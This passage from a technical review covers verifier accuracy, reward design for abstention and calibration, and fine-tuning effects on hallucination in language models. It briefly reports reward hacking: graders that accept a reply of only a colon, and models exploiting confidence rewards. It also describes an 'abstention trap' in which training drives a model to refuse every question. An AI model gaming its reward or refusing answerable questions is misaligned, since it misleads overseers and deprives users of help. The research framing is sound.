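In a pilot by Feng and colleagues, two language models gave short factual answers to questions from three commonly used question sets, and human annotators judged 115 of the answers right and 26 wrong. Exact matching rejected 48 of the right answers (42%) and accepted none of the wrong ones. A looser rule, which accepts any reply that contains a reference answer, rejected only 19 right answers but accepted two wrong ones.

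They then tested more verifiers on answers from five older question-answering systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Annotators looked up the facts themselves and judged 272 answers right and 112 wrong. In the table, J is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a J of 0. For verifiers that give partial scores, the error rates are average scoring errors.

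| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% | 0.17 |
| Reply contains a reference answer | 5.8% | 28.4% | 0.66 |
| BEM, a small model trained to recognize equivalent answers | 39.5% | 15.3% | 0.45 |
| PEDANTS, a trained classifier based on quiz rules | 31.8% | 16.4% | 0.52 |
| Language model giving a right-or-wrong verdict | 2.7% | 19.8% | 0.78 |
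| FactForm, a language model that can also consult retrieved facts | 7.3% | 8.2% | 0.85 |

Exact matching rejected about twice the share of right answers that it did in the pilot, perhaps because more of these systems answered in full sentences. Rejecting so many right answers can remove the incentive to answer for the model being trained. When Wei and colleagues replaced their model grader with a simple rule-based verifier, the trained model abstained on about 96% of questions.

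Part of the language model's 19.8%, which may look high for a task that seems easy, comes from the reference answers. Annotators judged answers by the facts, while the grader saw only the references. Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the original dataset marked wrong, based on those references, were factually right.

Studies find much closer agreement between model graders and people when the people also compare replies with the reference answer. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), two annotators labeled 400 short replies that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.97 and 0.93 between the grader and each annotator, and 0.95 between the two annotators. Agreement was highest on the mathematics replies in the sample. Model graders can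 therefore be about as consistent as people at comparing short answers, but their grades still reflect any faults in the reference answers.

FactForm is meant to correct those faults. It accepts replies that match a reference answer unless they also contain a serious error. It checks the others against a short note compiled from Wikipedia using only the question, so that the reply cannot influence which evidence is found. FactForm produced less than half as many false negatives as the right-or-wrong grader, but it accepted more wrong answers. It was also less accurate than that grader on answers that the dataset had marked right, and Feng and colleagues conclude that its extra cost may not be worthwhile when the key is complete and current. FactForm cost about $0.0034 per answer, compared with $0.0008 for a grader that used only the references. At those prices, grading eight replies to each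 of 5,000 questions on 12 passes of a training run would cost about $1,630 with FactForm and $380 with the references-only grader.

Other audits show that model graders err in different directions. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) checked a model grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions. The published percentages imply that the grader rejected 15% of right answers and accepted 3.2% of wrong ones. Some of the rejected answers agreed with the reference but were less specific. For *VisualNeedle* (2026), which asks about small details in images, human reviewers checked 1,800 automatic verdicts. The grader had accepted 61 of 1,007 wrong replies (6.1%) but rejected 3 of 793 right ones (0.4%).

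Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that answer-matching rules mostly err by rejecting correct replies and model graders by accepting wrong ones, though they found exceptions to both patterns. On one mathematics benchmark, a model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong replies, while a rule accepted none. Some model graders even accept a reply containing only a colon, so training against them could teach a model to produce such replies. A developer therefore has to measure the errors a rule or grader makes on the replies it will check.

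### A hand audit, step by step

Suppose a developer samples replies from the model at random and has people label them until there are 200 right replies, 200 wrong ones and 100 abstentions. The verifier then grades the same replies. These counts are made up, but the error rates are close to those in *Beyond Case Law*.

| Hand label | Verdict: right | Verdict: wrong | Verdict: not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
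| Right (200) | 170 | 22 | 8 |
| Wrong (200) | 6 | 180 | 14 |
| Not attempted (100) | 1 | 5 | 94 |

The verifier fails to accept 30 of the 200 right replies and accepts 6 of the 200 wrong ones. Writing ρ− for the false-negative rate and ρ+ for the false-positive rate,

$$\rho^- = \frac{30}{200} = 15\%, \qquad \rho^+ = \frac{6}{200} = 3\%, \qquad J = 1 - 0.15 - 0.03 = 0.82$$

If accepted replies earn 1 and all others earn 0, a right reply earns 0.85 on average and a wrong one earns 0.03. The difference, 0.82, is J, the share of the true reward signal that remains if the verifier's errors are random. J leaves out some errors that matter when abstentions have their own reward. In this audit, the verifier labeled 14 of the wrong replies (7%) as abstentions and 5 of the 100 real abstentions as wrong answers.

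A sample of this size leaves considerable uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval, calculated by the Wilson method that Xin also used, is 10.7% to 20.6% for ρ− and 1.4% to 6.4% for ρ+. The standard error of J is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{200} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

so its interval is roughly 0.77 to 0.87. Halving the width of these intervals would take about four times as many labels.

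If the verifier had accepted none of the 200 wrong replies, the bound used earlier for probing a model's knowledge would show only that ρ+ was below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. *VeRA* (2026) applied the same bound to an audit that found no errors in 209 generated mathematics problems, which gave an upper bound of 1.4% on the error rate. But many of the problems were variants of one another and could share a fault. Counting each of the 149 families once raised the bound to 2.0%.

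Similarly, a verifier that rejects one right reply to a question will often reject other right replies to it. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of rule-based checkers on eight replies to one question, though they note that the question's difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, 200 replies to 25 questions would provide about as much information as 42 replies to separate questions, so auditing one reply per question is better.

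Random sampling can also waste labels if errors are rare. Feng and colleagues scored 998 answers and had people label all 167 on which FactForm disagreed with at least one of three other graders, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831. They counted each of the 233 as about 3.6 answers so that the sample represented all 831. Without this weighting, difficult cases would have been overrepresented, making every grader look worse than it was.

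The people who label the replies should not see the verifier's verdicts. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) hid the verdicts in an audit of 150 replies, but ChatGPT proposed the labels and only one person reviewed them, so the audit could not show whether independent annotators would agree. Even careful annotators disagree on some replies. Two raters for *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) disagreed on 9 of 120 replies, and Feng and colleagues needed a third annotator to settle 44 of 400 cases. When ρ+ is calculated from only six replies, a few labeling mistakes can change it substantially, so at least two people should label each reply.

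The annotators also need to know whether to judge replies against the reference answer or against the facts. Judging against the reference answer finds only the verifier's errors. Judging against the facts also finds errors in the reference answers, so it measures how often training rewards wrong replies.

Finally, the replies must come from the model being trained, because a grader's error rates depend on how the model writes. In *Grading the Grader*, the lenient grader recognized 97% of right results after the system was prompted again for its answer, but only 35% in its longer first responses. Training can change a model's style in similar ways, and it can also make wrong replies more convincing. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier without reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong replies from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. It is less clear whether verifiers with reference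 answers deteriorate in the same way. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own replies at the start and end of training.

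## Choosing the rewards for right, wrong and "I don't know"

The rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions determine whether an unsure model earns more by guessing or by abstaining.

### When answering pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has probability q of being right. A binary reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so answering earns q on average and saying "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever q is above zero. Even a random guess at someone's birthday, which is right one time in 365, earns more on average (about 0.003) than "I don't know".

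A three-way reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering then earns on average

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

which is positive when q is greater than λ/(1+λ). This value is the answer threshold. The table shows it for four penalties, with the average reward for an answer that is 60% likely to be right.

| λ | Answer threshold | Average reward at q = 60% | Better choice at q = 60% |
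|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | Abstain |

A small λ is enough to discourage pure guessing. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a negative expected reward for any λ above 1/364. The size of λ matters mostly for facts that the model has only partly learned.

A model that applied the threshold perfectly would attempt a question only when q exceeded λ/(1+λ), so it would answer at least that fraction of attempted questions correctly. This holds only if the model estimates q well and the verifier makes no mistakes, since verifier errors move the threshold.

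Developers can reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. Kalai and colleagues show that penalizing a wrong answer by λ creates the same incentive as giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and λ/(1+λ) for an abstention. If an abstention earns a and a wrong answer earns w, answering has the higher expected reward when q, the probability of being right, is greater than (a − w)/(1 − w). If w is −1, abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 give thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

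According to this derivation, a binary reward should eliminate abstention, and in the *KARL* experiments on Natural Questions it did. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's abstention rate fell from 6.0% to zero, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 32.5% to zero. Llama's hallucination rate also fell, from 55.3% to 43.7%, because training turned many wrong answers into right ones. But Qwen's rose from 44.5% to 63.0%, because it had often abstained before training and most of its new attempts were wrong. So a binary reward always favors guessing, but it increases hallucination only if the new wrong answers outnumber the ones that training corrects.

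### Does grading sustain hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to benchmarks, arguing that under binary grading, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores, so they end up favoring models that guess. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

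One of their examples compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini answered nearly every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini abstained much more often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy over all questions was slightly lower.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the prompts of ordinary benchmarks, so that the model can take the penalty for an error into account. (The preprint pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) To see how this would change developers' incentives, they scored the consistency check described earlier, which withholds an answer if two attempts disagree. With no stated rule, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the check raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

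The argument has some gaps. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the analysis names both missing knowledge and the incentive to guess as causes, but does not separate them empirically. Training experiments can separate them better, because researchers can start from one model and vary only the reward. The loss of abstention under *KARL*'s binary reward is good evidence that the incentive to guess has an effect when it is part of the model's training, but it is not evidence about leaderboards, which affect models only through developers' choices. Developers can resist pressure from leaderboards, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy.

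*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) supports the argument with a benchmark study by Kirichenko and colleagues, in which fine-tuning for reasoning reduced models' ability to abstain by 24% on average. The average covers only two pairs of models.

The proposed remedy also depends on models following the stated rule. Moon (2026) tested this in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* on 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, which shows that the models responded to the option to abstain rather than to the threshold.

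Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. The four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested did better in that they abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below the zero they would have got by abstaining on everything.

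Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so benchmarks without one are closer to normal use. They also acknowledge that sorting replies into right answers, wrong answers and abstentions leaves out hedged answers and treats all errors as equally serious.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach is to have the model state how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence c between 0 and 1. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

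$$R = y - (c-y)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade probabilities. For an answer with probability q of being right, the average reward works out to

$$q(1-(1-c)^2) - (1-q)c^2 = q^2 - (c-q)^2$$

The second term is zero when c equals q and lowers the reward otherwise, so the model does best by stating its true probability of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper". A model that states its true probability gets an average reward of q², which rises with q, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

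For example, suppose a model's answer is 70% likely to be right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but it doesn't work in this combination because its penalty for misplaced confidence has no limit. If it replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A model could do better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that bounded proper rules, suitably scaled, avoid this problem.

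*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic reward, but only for the confidence that a model states in an answer it has already given, so the model cannot swap in a worse answer. However, this reward does nothing to make the answers more accurate.

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR with Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions normally require two supporting paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the information it needed. Accuracy was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with a binary reward. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 0.03 with RLCR and 0.37 with the binary reward. On mathematics problems, the error was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the binary reward.

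A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A better test is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Training with RLCR gave a score of 0.69 on this measure, compared with 0.50 for the binary reward, so the confidence learned with RLCR was informative but far from perfect.

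There is a close link between RLCR and the answer threshold. Consider a system that shows an answer only if the stated confidence c is at least some threshold t, and scores a shown answer 1 − t if it is right and −t if it is wrong. Adding up these scores over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$\int_0^c (y-t)\,dt = cy - \frac{c^2}{2}$$

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* shows that the RLCR reward equals twice this amount. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once, instead of for one value of λ.

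A model that states its confidence can still give a wrong answer. Either a separate rule has to withhold answers below the chosen threshold, or the user has to read the number and trust the answer less when it is low. Models may also be able to game the reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which generalizes the RLCR reward, reports that models exploited confidence rewards on practical datasets.

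### How GRPO can cancel the penalty

The threshold derivation assumes that training maximizes the average reward. GRPO instead updates the model using advantages. As noted earlier, dividing by the standard deviation when computing them cancels the size of the penalty whenever a group contains only two reward levels.

A group with two abstentions and six wrong replies produces the same update whether the penalty λ is 1 or 9. The penalty affects the update only in groups with correct replies, wrong replies and abstentions, as these made-up groups show.

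| Group of eight replies | Outcome | Advantage at λ = 1 | Advantage at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 abstain, 6 wrong | Abstain | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| | Wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 6 abstain | Right | +1.73 | +1.73 |
| | Abstain | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 2 right, 2 abstain, 4 wrong | Right | +1.51 | +1.10 |
| | Abstain | +0.30 | +0.89 |
| | Wrong | −0.90 | −1.00 |

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* reports that groups with all three outcomes were rare and became rarer during training. This probably explains why an earlier method, Explicit Risk Thresholding, failed with standard GRPO. It put a required accuracy p in each prompt and set the penalty for a wrong answer to p/(1 − p), which makes p the confidence threshold for answering, but the trained model behaved almost identically whatever the value of p.

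The remedy, which the researchers call RLEC, is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the group with two abstentions and six wrong replies, the mean reward is −0.75λ, so each abstention gets an advantage of 0.75λ. That is 0.75 when the accuracy requested in the prompt is 50% and 6.75 when it is 90%. The size of the penalty now affects the advantage, but prompts with a high requested accuracy can dominate training and make it unstable.

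To control this, RLEC multiplies all rewards for a prompt by (1 − p)^b. The threshold stays at p, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which choice earns more. With b at 0 the rewards are unchanged, and with b at 1 no penalty exceeds 1. When b was fixed at 0 throughout training, the abstention rate fluctuated sharply, and when it was fixed at 1, the model failed to distinguish the requested accuracies. RLEC therefore raises b steadily from 0 to 1.

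The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions, half from mathematics and half from HotpotQA, and tested it on eight benchmarks. With RLEC, raising the requested accuracy from 10% to 90% increased average abstention from about 19% to 49% and accuracy on attempted questions from about 68% to 81%. The same change had little effect with Explicit Risk Thresholding or with TruthRL, which uses a fixed λ of 1. When the researchers added division by the standard deviation back into RLEC, the requested accuracy largely stopped affecting its results, which is strong evidence for their explanation.

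The model responded to the accuracy target but did not reliably meet it. With the highest target, 90%, it was right on about 81% of the questions it attempted. The shortfall was much larger on *SimpleQA Verified*, where the model answered only about 5% of questions correctly when it had to answer all of them. Its accuracy there was on average 38 percentage points below the target, almost the same as with a binary reward (39 points), although the average target was only 45%. The model trained with RLEC incurred about half the penalty for errors that it did with the binary reward, but it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

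The researchers attribute errors on such benchmarks to missing knowledge, which leaves little for a target to change. But a model should abstain when it lacks knowledge, so the result also shows that this model often failed to recognize what it did not know.

RLEC and RLCR performed similarly overall. To compare them, the researchers withheld RLCR's answers when its stated confidence was below the target. With the 4-billion-parameter model, RLCR had the better overall score, but RLEC came closer to the requested accuracy. With a 30-billion-parameter model, RLEC did better on both. RLCR stated its confidence only in steps of 10 percentage points, so targets of 82% and 88% withheld the same answers.

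### The abstention trap

A three-way reward can also make a model abstain too much. *KARL* found that, early in training, most of the groups of replies that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In every such group, abstention gets a positive advantage as long as it earns more than a wrong answer, so the model quickly learns to abstain more, even on questions it could have answered. With batches of 64, the model soon abstained on everything. Every reply then earned the same reward, so all advantages were zero and learning stopped. *KARL* calls this the abstention trap.

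*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives the same collapse from theory and concludes that it can also disable the penalty for drifting from the earlier copy of the model. That penalty might otherwise have pulled the model back.

The trap shows that the threshold derivation depends on q staying fixed. Training can raise q by reinforcing right answers that the model gives only occasionally. Once the model starts abstaining on a question, it stops producing those answers, so training can't reinforce them. Abstaining may therefore prevent the model from recalling more, even if it is the best choice given what the model can recall now.

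*KARL* deals with this by changing both the reward and the order of training. Its reward depends on the whole group:

- If at least one reply is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1.
- If no reply is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1.

Training then has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use this group-dependent reward and the other half use a binary one. The binary reward is the same for wrong answers and abstentions, so groups that contain only those two outcomes cause no update and cannot push the model toward abstaining. The group-dependent reward keeps the model abstaining on some questions. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward, which turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions.

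The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions. The last two columns show the score per 100 questions if a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 or 3 points.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
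| Three-way reward (+1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| *KARL* | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

*KARL* outscored the three-way reward even at the latter's own penalty setting, λ = 1. This suggests that the three-way training did not maximize its own reward, as one would expect if the model had become too cautious too early. Per 100 questions, the model trained with *KARL* gave 7.8 more right answers than the one trained with the three-way reward, but also 5.2 more wrong ones. *KARL* is therefore the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 times the reward for a right one.

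Part of this difference comes from a lower answer threshold. In a group of eight replies where the other seven all attempt the question, a reply that abstains earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)⁷. If it answers, it earns +1 with probability q. Answering is therefore better once q is above about 20%, compared with 50% for the three-way reward. Larger groups lower the threshold further. *KARL*'s reward has no λ to adjust, so a developer who wants fewer errors and accepts more abstentions would have to change the reward itself.

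Tests of *KARL*'s parts show why it needs both stages.

| Version | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 50.6% | 18.0% | 31.4% |
| Group-dependent reward from the start | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| Only binary rewards in the first stage | 55.5% | 0% | 44.5% |
| Full method | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

Using the group-dependent reward from the start gave results close to those of the three-way reward. With only binary rewards in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining altogether and did not start again in the second stage, because there were no abstentions to reinforce. The second stage of the full method removed 14.7 wrong answers per 100 questions but also 7.9 right ones, so the reward did not separate known from unknown questions cleanly. *KARL* switches stages at a fixed time, and the researchers suggest that switching according to the model's progress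 would be better.

### Adjusting the reward for "I don't know"

The simplest alternative is to keep a three-way reward and try several values for abstention. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) did this with two small models on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Right answers earned +1 and wrong answers −1. The table shows the percentages of right, abstaining and wrong replies, along with thresholds calculated from the formula given earlier.

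| Abstention reward | Answer threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen-3-4B: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 100 / 0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

The first row matches the theory. Each question has four possible answers, so even a random guess is right 25% of the time, and at this reward abstaining never scores better on average than guessing. Higher rewards for abstaining increased abstention in both models, but by very different amounts. At a reward of 0, Granite abstained on 78% of questions, although it had answered nearly half of them correctly before training. Qwen changed more gradually and kept most of its right answers. Developers therefore need to tune the reward for each model,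 because a value that produces a useful balance in one can make another abstain on almost every question. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

On open-ended mathematics problems, the abstention reward alone had no effect on abstention. Before training, Granite abstained on only 0.03% of problems, so the algorithm had almost no "I don't know" replies to reinforce. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it never abstained. Jha and colleagues addressed this by first training the model to copy "I don't know" on a random 30% of questions. With that preparation and an abstention reward of −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% before any training to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

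*CalibraRL* sets the abstention reward separately for each question. It uses the numbers of right and wrong answers in the group to estimate the probability that the model's accuracy on that question is below 50%, and it rewards abstention more when that probability is high. For example, in a group of eight with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the estimate is about 94% and each abstention gets a reward of +0.44. With five right answers and one wrong one, the estimate is about 6% and the reward is −0.44. Unlike *KARL*, this method does not treat a single lucky answer as proof that the model knows the fact.

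*CalibraRL* also adds a Brier penalty to the reward for answers, using the average probability of a reply's tokens as the model's confidence. A confident wrong answer therefore lowers the reward more than a less confident one. In tests with two models on three question sets, all with documents in the prompt, the method reduced calibration error by 30.8% on average.

The Brier penalty in *CalibraRL* has a side effect. When every reply in a group is wrong and none abstains, the least confident answer gets the highest reward, so GRPO gives it a positive advantage and makes that false answer more likely. An ordinary three-way reward would cause no update from such a group.

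## Updating the model: target answers, preference pairs or reinforcement learning

GRPO is one of several ways to use verdicts to update the model. A developer can also train the model to copy the reference answers, to copy its own accepted replies, or to learn from pairs of right and wrong replies. The methods differ most in how they handle questions the model cannot answer.

### Four training objectives

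Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce a given text. For a question x with reference answer y, the loss is

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gives to y. Training makes the reference answer more probable whether or not the model ever produced it. This method needs no samples and no verifier.

In rejection sampling, the model answers each question several times, the verifier discards the wrong replies, and the model trains on the rest. If v(x, y) is 1 for an accepted reply and 0 for a rejected one, the loss is

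$$L_{\text{RS}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[v(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where π_old is the model that produced the samples. *STaR* used this method on reasoning problems. If the samples come from the current model, a small step that lowers this loss also raises the expected share of accepted replies. Rejection sampling with constantly renewed samples is therefore a simple form of reinforcement learning, with rewards of 1 and 0.

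Direct preference optimization (DPO) also uses the wrong replies. It takes pairs that consist of a better reply and a worse one, and compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, π_ref. Let m_w be the better reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the copy, and let m_l be the same ratio for the worse reply. DPO minimizes

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + \left(\frac{m_l}{m_w}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

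where β is a positive constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the right reply and halves that of the wrong one, the loss with β = 0.1 falls to about 0.63. Only m_l divided by m_w counts, so the loss can fall even while the right reply becomes less probable, provided the wrong one loses probability faster.

Online reinforcement learning draws new replies from the current model throughout training. GRPO gives token t of reply i the score

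$$s_{i,t} = \min\left(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\right)$$

where A_i is the advantage of reply i, w_{i,t} is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The algorithm averages the scores over the tokens of each reply, then over the replies in the group. It maximizes this average minus β times the model's drift from the frozen copy. Wei and colleagues set ε to 0.2 and β to 0.001. Once a token in a right reply has become 20% more probable, its score gives no further reason to raise it until the model draws new samples.

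The table shows how each method would use the eight replies about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, two of which are right, and replies about a birthday that the model never gets right.

| Method | Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace | A birthday the model never gets right |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on reference answers | Copies "Paris" from the answer key | Copies the true date |
| Rejection sampling | Copies "Paris" and "Paris, France" | No training |
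| DPO | Raises "Paris" relative to "New York" | No pair, unless the developer adds "I don't know" |
| GRPO | Raises two replies and lowers six | No update, unless some replies abstain and abstaining earns more |

### Training on facts the model does not know

Of the four methods, only SFT on the reference answers trains the model on true dates it has never produced. This can increase hallucination. The quickest way to reduce the loss on an unfamiliar birthday is to learn to answer such questions with a date, which raises the probability of the right date from near zero to about 1 in 365. Memorizing the particular date takes many more repetitions. Learning to give a date also makes the model less likely to answer "I don't know" when asked about any other unfamiliar birthday.

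In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how much fine-tuning on new facts increases hallucination, using Google's PaLM 2-S model and simple questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They sorted facts into four categories by how reliably the model answered before fine-tuning, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer under ten different prompts. They built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

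The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on separate development questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its accuracy on test questions had dropped. A regression across all the runs gave

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the training set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

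and explained 86% of the variance. Each additional tenth of the training set that consisted of learned unknown facts therefore cost about 0.8 points. The effect also appeared, though weaker, on types of fact absent from training. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, accuracy on facts the model had previously known best was 55.8%, compared with 98.4% after training on only such well-known facts.

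Among known facts, training on those the model answered correctly only some of the time gave the best overall accuracy, 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for those it always got right, so it is also a mistake to filter out every fact the model is uncertain about.

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) tested the learned habit more directly. The researchers proposed that a model faced with an unfamiliar question defaults to the single distribution of replies that would have minimized the loss on its unfamiliar training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, with the answers to unfamiliar questions split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved toward the same even split.

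They then trained three versions of the model on TriviaQA:

- With true answers throughout, the model gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions, it abstained more as questions became less familiar.
- With the same number of "I don't know" targets on randomly chosen questions, its abstentions did not depend on familiarity.

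Comparing the last two versions shows that a model can learn when to abstain, not just how often, if the targets match what it knows. Reinforcement learning produced a similar pattern. The model earned +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. On unfamiliar questions, it guessed when abstaining also earned −3, and abstained when doing so earned 0.

### Relabeling unknown questions

R-Tuning, which predates *TruthRL*, applies this idea by replacing the reference answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" before SFT. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a training set of half known and half unknown questions. The table shows their results, converted to shares of all test questions.

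| Training targets for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, early stopping | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know", early stopping | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know", 50 passes | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

Relabeling removed well over half of the wrong answers, but it also removed 4 to 7 right answers per 100 questions. It made long training much less harmful, since the model no longer had to memorize anything new.

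Fine-tuning on more accurate target answers does not always make a model more accurate. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write biographies and measured the share of claims that Wikipedia supported. Biographies written using retrieved documents scored 55.4%, compared with 39.1% for those written without them. But a model fine-tuned on the biographies written using retrieved documents scored 35.7%, lower than the 37.9% scored by a model fine-tuned on the others.

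With DPO the gap was much larger. Pairs drawn entirely from the model's own biographies, ranked by their factual scores, gave 41.6%, compared with 23.5% for pairs that ranked a biography written with retrieved documents above one written from memory. False claims per biography rose from 20.7 to 34.9. The preferred biography in the second kind of pair always came from the system with documents, so the model probably learned to imitate its level of detail without having the facts.

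### What later work confirmed and qualified

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced the harm with newer models from Alibaba and Meta in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026). In their main experiment, on Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy on known facts fell about 15 points from its peak as the model learned 8,000 unknown ones. When they left the unknown facts out, accuracy stayed stable.

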